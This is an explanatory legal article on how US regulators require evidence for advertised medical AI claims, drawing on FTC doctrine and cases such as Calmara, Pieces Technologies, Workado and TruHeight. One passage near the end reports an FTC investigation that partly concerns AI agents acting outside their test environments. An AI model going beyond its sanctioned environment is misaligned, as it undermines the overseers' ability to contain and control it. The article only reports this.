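# Substantiation Standards for Public Claims About AI Medical Capabilities

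## Kinds of medical AI claim and the law that asks for proof

In advertising law, substantiation is the evidence a seller must have for a factual claim before making it. This rule applies to AI companies when they promote their systems with medical claims, for example that a model passed a licensing exam, rarely makes mistakes, diagnoses better than doctors, or improves patient outcomes. Some of these companies sell tools for clinicians, while others sell general-purpose assistants that many people ask about their symptoms. Lawyers, doctors and regulators disagree about how much proof a company should have before making such claims and who should be able to demand it.

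The difficulty is partly that one sentence can serve several purposes. In a journal article, "our model matched specialists on 300 difficult cases" is a research result, which other scientists can check and criticize. On the company's home page, it is an advertisement. It may also help make the model a medical device, because US law counts software as a device when its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease, as Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), explained in *Medical Advertising* (2023).

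Companies can quickly turn research into promotion, as happened in July 2026. In the middle of that month, researchers at Stanford, Harvard and the ARISE network ran 1,100 real clinical cases through several AI systems and used roughly 13,000 physician annotations to score the answers for harm to patients. They called the resulting benchmark, a fixed set of cases with a scoring method, NOHARM. According to Fortune (2026), the systems included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and products for clinicians from two rivals, Doximity and OpenEvidence. Doximity's product came first. OpenEvidence's chief executive, Daniel Nadler, disputed Doximity's score and objected to letting AIs with perfect memories ask for re-tests. On July 20, OpenEvidence (2026) announced in a press release headline that physicians choose its product over every other AI chatbot combined, and credited an independent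 Stanford-Harvard study. The headline is about physicians' preferences, but a hurried reader could easily take it as a claim about accuracy.

### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company sells a general-purpose assistant called Larch. Its marketing staff might publish any of these sentences:

1. "Larch scored 94% on a medical licensing exam."
2. "Larch answers health questions correctly 94% of the time."
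3. "Larch diagnoses more accurately than doctors."
4. "People who ask Larch first get well sooner."

The exam sentence is a test-score claim, which says that a system reached a given result on an exam or benchmark. It is true if only two things happened: someone gave Larch those questions, and 94% of its answers matched the key. A careful reader would still want to know whether the company tested the version it now sells, and whether the questions were already in the training data.

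"Correctly 94% of the time" is an accuracy claim, meaning a claim about how often a system is right or wrong in use. The number is the same, but the questions now come from the public instead of an exam. An exam question sets out the relevant facts and usually has one agreed answer, while a person at home may leave facts out or mention the most important symptom last. To support the claim, the company would need a sample of the questions people actually ask and a defensible way of grading the answers. It would also need to know how serious the errors in the other 6% are, since a wrong answer about chest pain can do more harm than one about sunburn.

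A company makes a superiority claim when it says its system does better than doctors or a rival product, as in "more accurately than doctors." Whatever the company measures its system against is called the comparator. When the comparator is doctors, the result depends on which doctors took part, what they could look up and how long they had. Microsoft made a superiority claim in 2025 when it announced that its diagnostic system was four times as accurate as physicians.

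The last sentence is a benefit claim, a claim that using a system improves health or care. Such a claim is causal, so the company is telling people that they will do better with Larch than they would without it. A correct answer alone is not enough for that, because the user also has to understand the advice, believe it and act on it in time.

Each of these four claims requires the company to have more evidence from outside the test than the one before, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones. A system that is usually wrong can still outperform doctors if they are wrong more often. An assistant that is worse than a doctor might still help someone who has no doctor to see.

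Real advertisements mix these kinds of claim. SafelyYou, which sells an AI fall-detection system to assisted-living and memory-care homes, advertised "over 99% accuracy," "industry-leading capabilities and reliability," and a system "proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care." Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope*, a law firm's note on the case, quotes all of these. The word "proven" also makes the benefit claim an establishment claim, meaning that the advertiser states or implies that tests or studies prove it.

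### Deception and net impression

The main US law on public claims about medical AI is the Federal Trade Commission Act. Section 5 bans unfair or deceptive business conduct, and Section 12 bans false advertisements for products that include drugs and devices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set out its test for deception in a 1983 letter to Congress. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does (FTC, 1983). The agency does not have to show that an advertisement deceived anyone.

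The FTC staff's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* (December 2022) extends "advertising" beyond paid space to press releases, media interviews, trade shows, conferences, social media, and promotion that reaches the public through doctors. A founder who praises a model's diagnostic ability on a podcast to win customers is advertising it.

A company is responsible for both its express claims, which it states outright, and its implied claims, which a reasonable audience infers from the rest. The FTC identifies implied claims by an advertisement's net impression, which is what a reasonable member of the audience would take from the whole advertisement, regardless of its literal wording. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because people may read only the headline. If reasonable people could interpret an advertisement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable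 for the false one. The FTC does not hold a seller to outlandish interpretations (its old example is the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark), and it generally leaves alone puffery that nobody takes seriously.

So Larch's maker could make an accuracy claim, and perhaps even a benefit claim, without stating either, by publishing the exam score with a photograph of a relieved patient and a button inviting people to ask about their symptoms. In a similar example from the staff, an advertisement says that 90% of cardiologists regularly take a certain vitamin supplement, and the staff conclude that it probably also implies some benefit for the heart. By the same reasoning, a headline saying that physicians choose one chatbot over all others probably implies that the chatbot is better at medicine.

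How well that analogy holds depends on the audience. The FTC judges advertising aimed at doctors in light of what doctors know, and a doctor can more easily than a patient tell a finding about usage from one about accuracy. A press release on an open newswire reaches both doctors and patients.

Companies often add a line saying that their assistant does not give medical advice, but the staff guidance suggests that this offers little protection. In one example, a phone app is advertised as treating acne with flashing lights, with a disclaimer directly below, in the same size and style of print, saying that it is for entertainment only. The staff consider the disclaimer ineffective because it contradicts the claim. More generally, a disclosure fails if a significant minority of consumers still come away with the misleading message. Qualifiers such as "promising" or "preliminary" also fail,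 because the staff expect consumers to take them as praise.

A medical AI company will seldom succeed by arguing that a claim was immaterial, because the FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material.

### Evidence in hand before the claim

The FTC (1984) explained in its policy statement on substantiation why sellers must have support for a claim before they make it. When a seller makes an objective claim, buyers assume that the seller has a good reason to believe it, and they would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller without such a reason has therefore misled them, even if the claim is true.

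The FTC can therefore bring two separate charges, falsity and lack of substantiation. If Larch's maker advertises "correctly 94% of the time" based on the exam alone, it breaks the law on the day it publishes, even if a careful study a year later finds 94% in real use. In practice the consequences may be mild. Under the 1984 statement, the Commission may consider later evidence when it decides whether to bring a case, whether gaps in the earlier evidence mattered in practice, and how broad an order to impose. The statement adds that a complaint is often inappropriate once the evidence proves the claim true. But a company cannot count on this leniency, and it cannot make up for inadequate evidence by commissioning entirely new research after the FTC contacts it.

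A seller must generally have a reasonable basis for a claim, meaning enough evidence to justify it given the product, the claim and the stakes, including the cost of doing the research. If the seller mentions a level of support, as in "tests prove," it must have at least that level. Health claims usually face a stricter standard, competent and reliable scientific evidence, which means tests or studies that qualified people have done objectively, with methods that experts in the field accept as accurate. The evidence must also be good enough and plentiful enough in light of everything else scientists know on the question.

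FTC staff go further in the 2022 guidance, where they expect that claims of a health benefit will generally need randomized controlled trials (RCTs), which assign people by chance to an intervention or a comparison and measure the difference. Customer surveys never suffice for claims about a health product's effects, and staff treat a practitioner's observations of patients as anecdote. On that reading, favorable reports from doctors, however many, would not substantiate Larch's fourth sentence.

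The reach of this guidance is less settled than it sounds. It is the staff's interpretation and lacks the force of law, and most of its examples concern dietary supplements, although the staff apply the same principles to any health-related product. Harrison (2026), in *Inside The Ad Law Tool Kit*, a practitioner's summary for marketers, describes the standard as flexible and not necessarily requiring a clinical study of the product itself. For AI, the guidance is harder to apply to the middle of the Larch list than to its ends. The staff had benefit claims in mind when they asked for trials. If readers take a bare exam score as no more than a score, it needs an honest record of the exam. Accuracy and superiority claims describe how well a system performs without promising anyone better health, and it is much less obvious what evidence experts would want for them.

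In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on AI that, as Reed Smith (2026) notes, gives AI products no exemption from Section 5. The proposal (FTC, 2026) mainly targets companies that secretly steer their systems' outputs toward ideological ends, so it does little to settle what evidence a medical claim needs.

### Who can act

The FTC can demand a company's evidence by letter or by formal order. It can then seek corrective advertising, an order to stop the claim and, in some cases, refunds or civil penalties. It rarely makes these inquiries public before they end, and the 1984 statement gives patients and hospitals no right to see the evidence.

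The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and drugs. It has had working agreements with the FTC since at least 1954. Under the current one, the 1971 *Memorandum of Understanding*, the FTC takes the lead on whether device advertising is true, and the FDA takes the lead on labeling, which includes brochures and instructions that accompany a product. The agreement makes an exception for prescription drugs, whose advertising the FDA regulates. Officials told GAO that they treat restricted devices the same way. These are devices, such as pacemakers, that companies may sell only with a licensed practitioner's authorization or under special conditions set by regulation.

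The FTC also handles advertising for devices marketed without completing the FDA's premarket process. If Larch has never been through that process, the FTC handles its advertising whether or not the maker's claims make it a device. The FDA would review the same advertisement for different problems. Its officials told GAO that they mainly look for violations such as promoting an unapproved use, and that they generally do not act on falsity alone.

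The FTC does not pre-approve advertising. According to Morgan Lewis (2025), the FDA generally does not pre-approve the wording of device promotion, except for restricted devices and those in class III, the highest-risk category. Between 2018 and 2022, the FDA took 255 enforcement actions over device advertising and the FTC took 67 public ones. Those totals include warning letters and cover every type of device, in a market with millions of devices. Officials at both agencies told GAO that they were short of resources.

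State attorneys general can act under their own states' consumer protection laws without waiting for federal action. Competitors can sue for false advertising, but they must prove more than the FTC, which can win by showing that a company lacked evidence for its claim. A competitor generally has to prove that the claim is false or misleading. According to Kilpatrick Stockton, it must also show that the deception is likely to influence purchases and that it has lost sales or goodwill or is likely to. Doximity tried this route after OpenEvidence sued it over trade secrets, accusing OpenEvidence of promoting itself with false claims (Van Alstin, *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue each other*). Hughes (2026), in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, reported in October that the two had settled, so the case will not end in a verdict on those claims.

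The advertising industry also reviews itself, through the National Advertising Division of the nonprofit BBB National Programs. Companies challenge each other's advertising there, and the Division also opens inquiries on its own, as it did with SafelyYou. *NAD Continues To Scrutinize AI Claims* (Mon, 2026) counts an inquiry into another AI fall detector, from Kami Vision, as the Division's fourth on AI in 12 months. Taking part is voluntary, and the FTC does not treat the Division's findings as binding.

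### Four views

People who debate these rules fall roughly into four camps. The first would bar companies from making health claims for an AI system until randomized trials support them. The second would match the required evidence to what a claim conveys and the harm it could do if false, so a claim about an exam score would need less support than a promise of recovery. The third considers any system promoted for diagnosis or treatment a medical device and would require FDA review before a company offers it. The fourth relies on the constitutional protection of commercial speech, meaning speech that proposes or promotes a sale, and would make regulators prove a claim false before punishing it.

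## How regulators have treated medical AI claims so far

In four US cases, regulators found the evidence for medical AI claims inadequate. The cases concerned two melanoma apps, an app for spotting sexually transmitted infections, and software that summarizes hospital patients' records. All four ended by agreement, so no judge ruled on how much evidence would have been enough. The best guide to the standard is therefore the evidence each regulator listed as missing and the promises it required from the company.

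### The melanoma apps

In February 2015 the FTC announced cases over two phone apps, MelApp and Mole Detective. Users photographed a mole and entered other information about it, and the app rated the risk of melanoma as low, medium or high. The FTC alleged that the sellers lacked adequate evidence for their claims that the apps could analyze this risk accurately, even at an early stage. When it approved the final order, the FTC noted that Health Discovery Corporation, which sold MelApp, had also called this accuracy scientifically proven, which is an establishment claim. Mole Detective's seller also made a benefit claim, promising in its advertising early detection and therefore a better chance of survival, according to the legal news site Mondaq (2015).

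Health Discovery and Kristi Kimball, who had developed Mole Detective, both settled. Neither may claim that a device detects or diagnoses melanoma without competent and reliable scientific evidence from clinical tests of the device on people. Published research showing that computers can classify photographs of skin would not count, because it does not test this product. A trial run on stored images would probably not count either, since nobody in it is using the app on their own skin. The FTC did not require a randomized trial, so a company could presumably support a detection claim by having people scan their moles and comparing the app's ratings with biopsy results.

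The settlements were small. One app cost $1.99 and the other up to $4.99. Health Discovery gave up $17,963 and Kimball $3,930. Avrom Lasarow, a British marketer who had taken over Mole Detective in August 2012, did not settle until August 2015, when he agreed to pay about $58,000. According to Mondaq, the app's US sales in 2012 and 2013 were more than $50,000, so he paid roughly what it had brought in. When he settled, Jessica Rich, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said the agency had found no scientific evidence that the app could assess melanoma risk accurately. The FTC's power to recover money through the courts has shrunk since then.

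The commissioners voted 4-1 for the cases in February. Maureen Ohlhausen, who dissented, argued that a health app can be useful without being as accurate as a doctor, and that the FTC should not demand so much proof if the developer makes the app's limits clear. Her argument is reasonable for an app that prompts people to see a dermatologist, but weaker for one that can also tell someone a mole is low risk, because a person with an early melanoma may then not seek care.

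### Calmara

In March 2024 a San Francisco startup, HeHealth, launched Calmara, an app for checking a sexual partner for infections. The 19th (2024), a nonprofit news outlet, reported that HeHealth marketed the app heavily to women. Users would upload a photograph of their partner's penis and get back a verdict of "Clear!" or "Hold!!!", with a disclaimer that the partner was not necessarily free of all infections. The advertising promised "clear, science-backed answers" and an accuracy of up to 94.4% in detecting more than ten conditions, including syphilis, herpes and HPV.

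HeHealth did have a study, by Lao-Tzu Allan-Blitz and colleagues, but the FTC (2024) described its problems in the letter that closed the investigation. The researchers had already acknowledged several of them. Some of the images that HeHealth used to train and test the model came from people who had never had a laboratory test for infection. Nobody knew for certain whether those people were infected, so a high score on their images shows only that the model agreed with the labels. The researchers had also tested the model on relatively few images, which made the accuracy figure imprecise.

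The study also failed to support the advertising in other ways. The researchers had trained and tested the model on four infections, while HeHealth advertised ten or more. The model had learned to recognize visible signs such as marks and lesions, so staff expected it to do far worse with people who were infected but had no symptoms. That is a serious gap for this product because someone who can see a sore already has a reason to be careful, and the people most likely to rely on "Clear!" are those whose partner looks healthy.

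The staff also noted that four of the study's five authors were HeHealth employees or paid consultants. It is hard to say how much this affected the staff's assessment. Companies fund much of the research on their own products, and the legal standard requires that qualified people do the work objectively, which paid researchers can do. The study's other flaws would have been enough on their own.

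On June 10, FTC staff sent HeHealth a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information, and asked for its evidence. The next day they sent a Notice of Penalty Offenses, which the staff use to notify a company that the Commission has already found certain conduct unlawful, so that the company can't later claim it didn't know. HeHealth then risked penalties of up to $51,744 for each further violation. The matter was over by July 11.

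HeHealth agreed to withdraw Calmara and its other detection app by July 15 instead of doing a better study to defend the claim. It also agreed to remove the advertising, delete customers' personal information, and refund US customers who had paid but not received the service and who had answered its refund notice. Its two founders promised that neither they nor any company they control would misrepresent the accuracy of a similar product.

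These terms were looser than those of 2015. HeHealth made its promises in a letter to staff, not in an order. For future products, the founders promised only what the law already requires, with no mention of clinical testing. The staff said they were closing the case partly because Calmara had few US users and sales, and that closing it did not mean they had found no violation. Still, the app was gone within about four months of its launch, sooner than a lawsuit would have achieved.

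### Texas and Pieces Technologies

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals generative AI that drafts summaries of inpatients' conditions and treatment inside the electronic health record. By September 2024, the software had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. Pieces advertised separate rates for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, which are statements in a summary that the model made up. It claimed a critical rate below 0.001% and a severe rate below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure.

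On September 18, 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*, 2024). According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Paxton's office alleged that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the company's product and giving it patient data in real time. The office said its investigation had found that the company's advertised error rates were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. It did not publish its own figure.

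The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, a kind of settlement under the state's consumer protection law. It runs for five years, and Pieces paid no money under it. When Pieces advertises an accuracy figure, it must either define the measure and explain how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing consistent with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers how to use the products and how the products could cause harm.

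Pieces disputed the attorney general's announcement almost at once. It denied wrongdoing, stood by its hallucination rate, and told the HIPAA Journal that the agreement concerned only that rate. According to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), Pieces also said that the agreement does not mention the safety of its products and that no evidence shows the public interest was ever at risk. It objected to any suggestion of a financial settlement and said it had signed to show leadership and cooperation. The state can cancel the agreement after one year if Pieces asks.

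Pieces is right that the state had not shown that a bad summary hurt anyone. Its claim that the agreement has nothing to do with safety is harder to accept, since the terms require the company to warn customers about harm. Part of the dispute is about what the reported rate of severe hallucinations means. Pieces said that the industry has no common scale for how serious a hallucination is, and that the company had spent several years building one. But if each company decides which errors are "severe," a hospital can't interpret the rate without seeing the definition. The hospital would also need to know how many summaries were checked, since a rate that low takes a very large sample to establish. The disclosure terms address this problem, and Pieces's own point about the lack of a common scale is a good reason for them.

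The customers in this case were institutions with their own doctors and purchasing departments. Even with that expertise, a hospital can't easily check an error rate of one in 100,000 before it buys, and it may have to rely on the seller's figure even more than someone who downloads a mole app does. Some health systems also had a financial interest. Children's Health and OSF HealthCare were prominent investors in a $25 million funding round that Pieces had announced about a week before the settlement.

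### Cases outside medicine

The FTC has treated other AI products similarly, and two of these cases are directly relevant to medical claims. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. In its notice of the proposed settlement, the FTC (2025) quoted a claim that the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of AI-written text. Workado also said it had built the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC's complaint, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, and independent testing on general text found it was right 53% of the time, which is barely better than guessing if the test used equal amounts of human and AI text.

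According to the FTC, its final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its AI detection tool without competent and reliable evidence that the tool performs as claimed. The order does not set out which tests would count. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, concludes that this standard is still developing for AI and will likely require information about how a company trained and tested its model. A medical AI company risks the same gap between claim and evidence when it advertises an exam score as an accuracy rate.

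DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" as a substitute for a human one, which is a superiority claim or something close to one. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits. The FTC did not need to show that the chatbot gave bad legal advice, because DoNotPay had compared it to a professional without evidence for the comparison. An AI company that claimed its product was as good as a doctor without testing it would face the same charge.

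The FTC's cases against Air AI and Growth Cave are less useful for medicine because both were largely about how much money buyers could expect to make. Air AI sold conversational software that it said could replace human customer service staff, and Growth Cave sold business opportunities in which AI would supposedly do much of the work. The cases do show that the agency kept bringing AI cases after its leadership changed in January 2025.

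### The Rytr reversal

The FTC has changed its position on one AI case, against Rytr, which sold an AI writing service that could write customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving users the means to deceive people, and of unfairness, because one user could generate large numbers of reviews with no regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and the final order that December banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

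A year later Ferguson was chairman, and the Commission withdrew the order with Rytr's consent. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told the agency to review its past orders and seek to change or drop those that unduly burden AI innovation. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, Ferguson and Commissioner Mark Meador concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr knew its users would break the law, or that anyone had posted a false review. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit. On the unfairness charge, they found no sign that consumers had suffered substantial injury or were likely to.

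A company that exaggerates what its own product can do cannot rely on this reasoning. Rytr's alleged offense was supplying a tool that others might misuse, while HeHealth and Workado made claims of their own that they could not support. Ferguson and Meador drew this distinction when they wrote that the agency would continue to hold companies accountable for deceiving consumers about what their generative AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example. The review of old orders could in principle extend to those against DoNotPay and Workado, but the argument that undid the Rytr order would be of little help there.

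### The proposed statement on accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a statement on what it calls the "suppression of accuracy." As the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains, the agency quotes AI companies' own advertising to argue that they have spent years marketing their systems as giving the best answer possible within technical and resource limits. By this reasoning, a company deceives users if it deliberately steers its system toward some other goal without telling them. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, lists the FTC's examples, which include changing outputs to advance ideological aims, respond to political pressure, or avoid liability under state law. The FTC singles out Colorado's AI law, which can make AI companies liable for discriminatory outcomes when their customers use the systems, and suggests that federal law overrides state laws that require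 this kind of deception.

Hallucinations and other inaccuracies that come from the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concern for the FTC, because the company has not chosen them. If Larch, the imaginary assistant from the previous section, invents a drug dose, its maker has not deceived the user under this theory. But if the maker, worried about a state discrimination law, trains Larch to play down real differences in disease risk between ethnic groups, that could be deception unless the company discloses it prominently. A line in the terms of service would not be enough.

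This does not cover advertising, though someone could read it as an excuse for medical errors. A company that says its assistant almost never hallucinates has made an accuracy claim and needs evidence for it, whatever causes the errors. The FTC's premise might make it easier to bring a case about medical claims. If ordinary AI marketing implies that a system's answers are accurate, the company should have evidence for that implied claim. A company could reply that, by the FTC's own account, users expect accuracy only within technical limits, and that they know AI systems make mistakes.

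The proposal has little legal force. BCLP's *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive* (2026), another law firm's commentary, notes that a policy statement is the weakest tool the agency has and that putting a draft out for public comment is unusual. All but one of the proposal's examples are hypothetical, and the real one is a traditional case about a company that exaggerated what its customer service AI could do. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the FTC misunderstands both how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. The second objection is fair for medicine, because doctors often disagree about the right answer, and a developer has to choose whose judgment to train a model on.

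The FTC's two sitting commissioners both voted to seek comments by July 31 on the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC appears not to have issued a final version by early December.

### Large developers

The companies in the medical cases were all small. Criticism of large technology companies' AI advertising has so far come mainly from the National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own reviewer, and has concerned claims unrelated to health. In 2025 the Division told Apple to change advertising that presented some Apple Intelligence features as available before they were. The same year it reviewed Microsoft's claim that most users of its Copilot assistant said it made them more productive. It found that the survey behind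 the claim measured how productive people felt, which is a poor basis for claiming they got more done, and recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or disclose its basis. Both companies disagreed with some of the findings but agreed to comply.

The Microsoft decision matters for medicine because companies that sell AI to doctors often cite user surveys, which FTC staff already reject as proof of a health benefit. A company could instead compare the decisions doctors make with and without the tool. The Division has also inquired into two AI health products, the fall detectors from SafelyYou and Kami Vision.

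The FTC is now investigating some of the largest AI developers, though not over medical claims. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* cites reports from the end of September 2026 confirming a formal investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems for safety. The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. Ferguson has also rejected the idea that an AI agent's actions could excuse the company behind it, comparing the agent to a tool following someone's instructions. If that view were applied to advertising, a company would have little room to blame its chatbot for the chatbot's claims about its own medical skill.

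A case over a large developer's medical claims would probably differ from the earlier ones. The melanoma apps' sellers had no adequate evidence, and HeHealth had one weak study. A large developer is likely to have several studies by competent researchers using large sets of cases, so the dispute would be over whether they support the advertised claim, such as Microsoft's claim that its system was four times as accurate as physicians. A large developer could also afford to go to court instead of settling. But FTC staff cited Calmara's small number of US users and sales as a reason for dropping the matter, and a company whose assistant answers health questions from many millions of people could not expect the same treatment.

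## The view that health claims need randomized trials

Judges have agreed with the FTC that the sellers of a pain cream and of pomegranate juice needed controlled clinical trials to support their health claims. No judge has ruled on how much evidence a medical AI claim needs. People who want the same rule for AI rely on those rulings and on the argument that buyers can find out little for themselves.

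A buyer can tell at once whether a flashlight works, but someone who asks Larch about back pain and feels better two weeks later can't tell whether Larch helped, because back pain often eases by itself. Larch's maker can't tell either, even with a million such users, because people who consult an assistant may be younger or less ill than people who don't, and could do better even if the assistant did nothing. If researchers randomly assign people to Larch or a comparison group, the groups differ at the start only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap in results chance is likely to produce. A larger gap is probably due to Larch.

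Mistakes are also hard to see from outside. If Larch tells someone that a heart attack is indigestion, that person may die before reporting the error, and the company's feedback will come from other users.

Doctors recommend many things without trials behind them, which is an obvious objection to this view. Meir Stampfer, a Harvard researcher who testified for the FTC in the pomegranate case, admitted doing so for diet and exercise. But according to the D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, he distinguished advice based on the best available evidence from a statement that research has established a causal link. On this view, a doctor may suggest Larch and anyone may use it, but its maker may not promise better health until it has a trial.

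### Pain cream and pomegranate juice

Aspercreme is a cream for sore joints. Its name and advertising suggested that it contained aspirin, but it contains a different, related chemical. In 1984 the FTC ruled that the seller, Thompson Medical, needed two well-controlled clinical trials before it could claim that the cream relieved arthritis pain.

In the opinion, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1984), the commissioners explained why users' experience was not enough. Arthritis pain comes and goes. Hopeful patients can feel better on an ineffective treatment for long periods, and doctors who know what they prescribed can fool themselves in the same way. Many users also take other painkillers, and rubbing a sore joint is soothing whatever is in the cream. The commissioners also considered the cost of a trial, which was $10,000 to $15,000. Aspercreme's sales in 1981 were nearly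 $6 million, so two trials would have cost at most about half a percent of that year's sales.

Thompson Medical appealed, arguing that the requirement would destroy its business. In *Thompson Medical Co., Inc. v. F.T.C.* (1986), the D.C. Circuit replied that a company has no right to stay in business if it can do so only through misleading advertising. Until the company had evidence, the judges wrote, "it should not say what it cannot prove." The company also objected that the FTC had never before demanded clinical trials for a plain claim that a product works, as opposed to a claim that tests prove it works. The judges accepted that this seemed to be new, but upheld the requirement because the FTC had weighed the facts of the case, using factors from its 1972 Pfizer decision, instead of applying an automatic rule.

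POM Wonderful advertised that its pomegranate juice and supplements could treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. It had sponsored dozens of studies but advertised their results selectively. For heart disease, it kept citing a small study without randomization or a placebo and did not mention that two later, larger studies had contrary results. The FTC's experts testified that specialists would require randomized, placebo-controlled trials in which neither participants nor researchers know who is getting the real product. The D.C. Circuit found that this testimony supported the FTC's ruling.

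POM argued that requiring randomized trials was too onerous because participants would know whether they were eating the fruit, because depriving people of nutrients is unethical, and because trials are expensive. The judges pointed out that POM had already run trials with a lookalike drink, and saw no reason why going without pomegranate juice would be unethical. They said a company that can't afford a trial can make a more modest claim and clearly disclose the limits of its evidence. This last point is the most relevant to AI because it applies to any product.

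The court did reject one part of the FTC's order, which would have required two randomized trials for any disease claim POM made in the future. The judges imagined a supplement that a single large, perfectly run trial had shown to prevent a disease. Under the order, the seller couldn't tell people about that benefit without adding, falsely, that the evidence was inconclusive. The judges held that the FTC had not justified such a broad rule under the First Amendment, and cut the requirement to one trial.

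Neither ruling makes randomized trials a rule for all health products. In both cases the FTC relied on evidence about what experts in the relevant field require, and the judges decided only whether that evidence was enough to support the FTC's finding. An AI company could present experts who say its own field requires something different. In the POM case the FTC also confined itself to disease claims, leaving open what general health claims need. It said that claims with no causal assertion might need less.

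### What the staff made of these cases

FTC staff turned these and other cases into general advice in 2022. Their previous guide, from 1998, covered dietary supplements. According to *It's Not Just for Dietary Supplements Anymore*, a comparison of the two by the law firm King & Spalding, the older guide said the FTC would consider all competent research, including animal and laboratory studies, whereas staff now generally expect trials. *FTC Revises Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023), by the law firm Cooley, describes the basic legal framework as largely unchanged and the standards as clearer.

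In the preface, FTC staff include health apps and diagnostic tests among the products in more than 200 cases since 1998. One of their examples is a program of mental exercises that its seller calls "clinically proven to improve memory," in an advertisement featuring a man who has misplaced his keys. Users in a controlled study had improved on three laboratory tests of working memory. The staff conclude that the study doesn't support the claim because it didn't test other types of memory, including the type people use to find their keys. A well-run trial can therefore fail to support a claim if it measures something other than what the claim promises. If doctors who used Larch scored higher on written cases in a randomized trial, Larch's maker still couldn't tell patients that they would recover faster.

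The staff accept observational studies instead of trials only when trials aren't feasible and experts in the field consider the substitute acceptable. Their example is a supplement for keeping good vision into old age, because a trial would be very difficult and costly and would take at least ten years.

### TruHeight

In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which claimed that its gummies, capsules and protein shakes would make children and teenagers taller. According to the FTC's *TruHeight Complaint*, the company relied mainly on one study, which it had sponsored and which measured 32 participants over six months. The FTC alleged that the study was too small and too short, lacked proper randomization, and failed to control for sleep and nutrition. The study had also tested only one of about a dozen products in the line.

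The FTC charged the company separately for claiming that its products work and for claiming that clinical tests prove it. It alleged that the second claim was false because the company did not have the proof it advertised. An AI company that calls its assistant "clinically proven" because of a benchmark result would risk the same charge.

In NutraIngredients' *FTC order in TruHeight case signals scrutiny of height claims* (2026), TruHeight co-founder Eden Stelmach defended the research by arguing that a placebo-controlled trial is hard to run in children and teenagers because their eating, sleep and exercise vary so much and nobody can monitor them closely. But that variation is a good reason to randomize, since it tends to spread good and bad sleepers across both groups. Randomization does this reliably only when the groups are large, and 32 participants are too few.

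TruHeight settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC later made the order final, with a $4 million judgment, of which the company and its founders have to pay $750,000 because they can't afford more. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars them from making height claims without competent and reliable scientific evidence. That evidence must include randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled human testing whenever experts in the relevant condition would generally require it. For claims about an AI assistant, the equivalent experts would be people who study and treat the condition, and benchmark specialists would have less say. The company must also keep the records outsiders would need to check a study, such as the protocol, raw data, information on dropouts, and contracts between sponsor and researchers.

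The order covers foods, drugs and supplements, so it places no duty on software companies. But in the FTC's announcement, Christopher Mufarrige, the head of its consumer protection bureau, said the underlying rule applies to health claims about "products or services," which would include a chatbot. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the complaint alleged no physical harm from the supplements. If the FTC asks for trials where families lost only money, people who favor trials can fairly ask why it should accept weaker evidence for a product whose mistakes could injure someone.

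*Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (2026), which Commissioner Meador joined, cited Thompson Medical and POM as precedents for the evidence the FTC expects. In a footnote, the two commissioners took no position on whether a single company-sponsored study could ever be enough. They added that the FTC may consider conflicts of interest and whether other researchers have repeated a result or could do so.

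This open question matters more for AI than for gummies because developers test their own systems, and outside researchers can't repeat a test once the developer has withdrawn the model. The D.C. Circuit thought one excellent trial could sometimes justify a claim, but it did not discuss who had paid for the trial. A developer could reduce doubts by publishing its protocol in advance, having an outside team run the trial, and keeping the old model available to researchers afterward.

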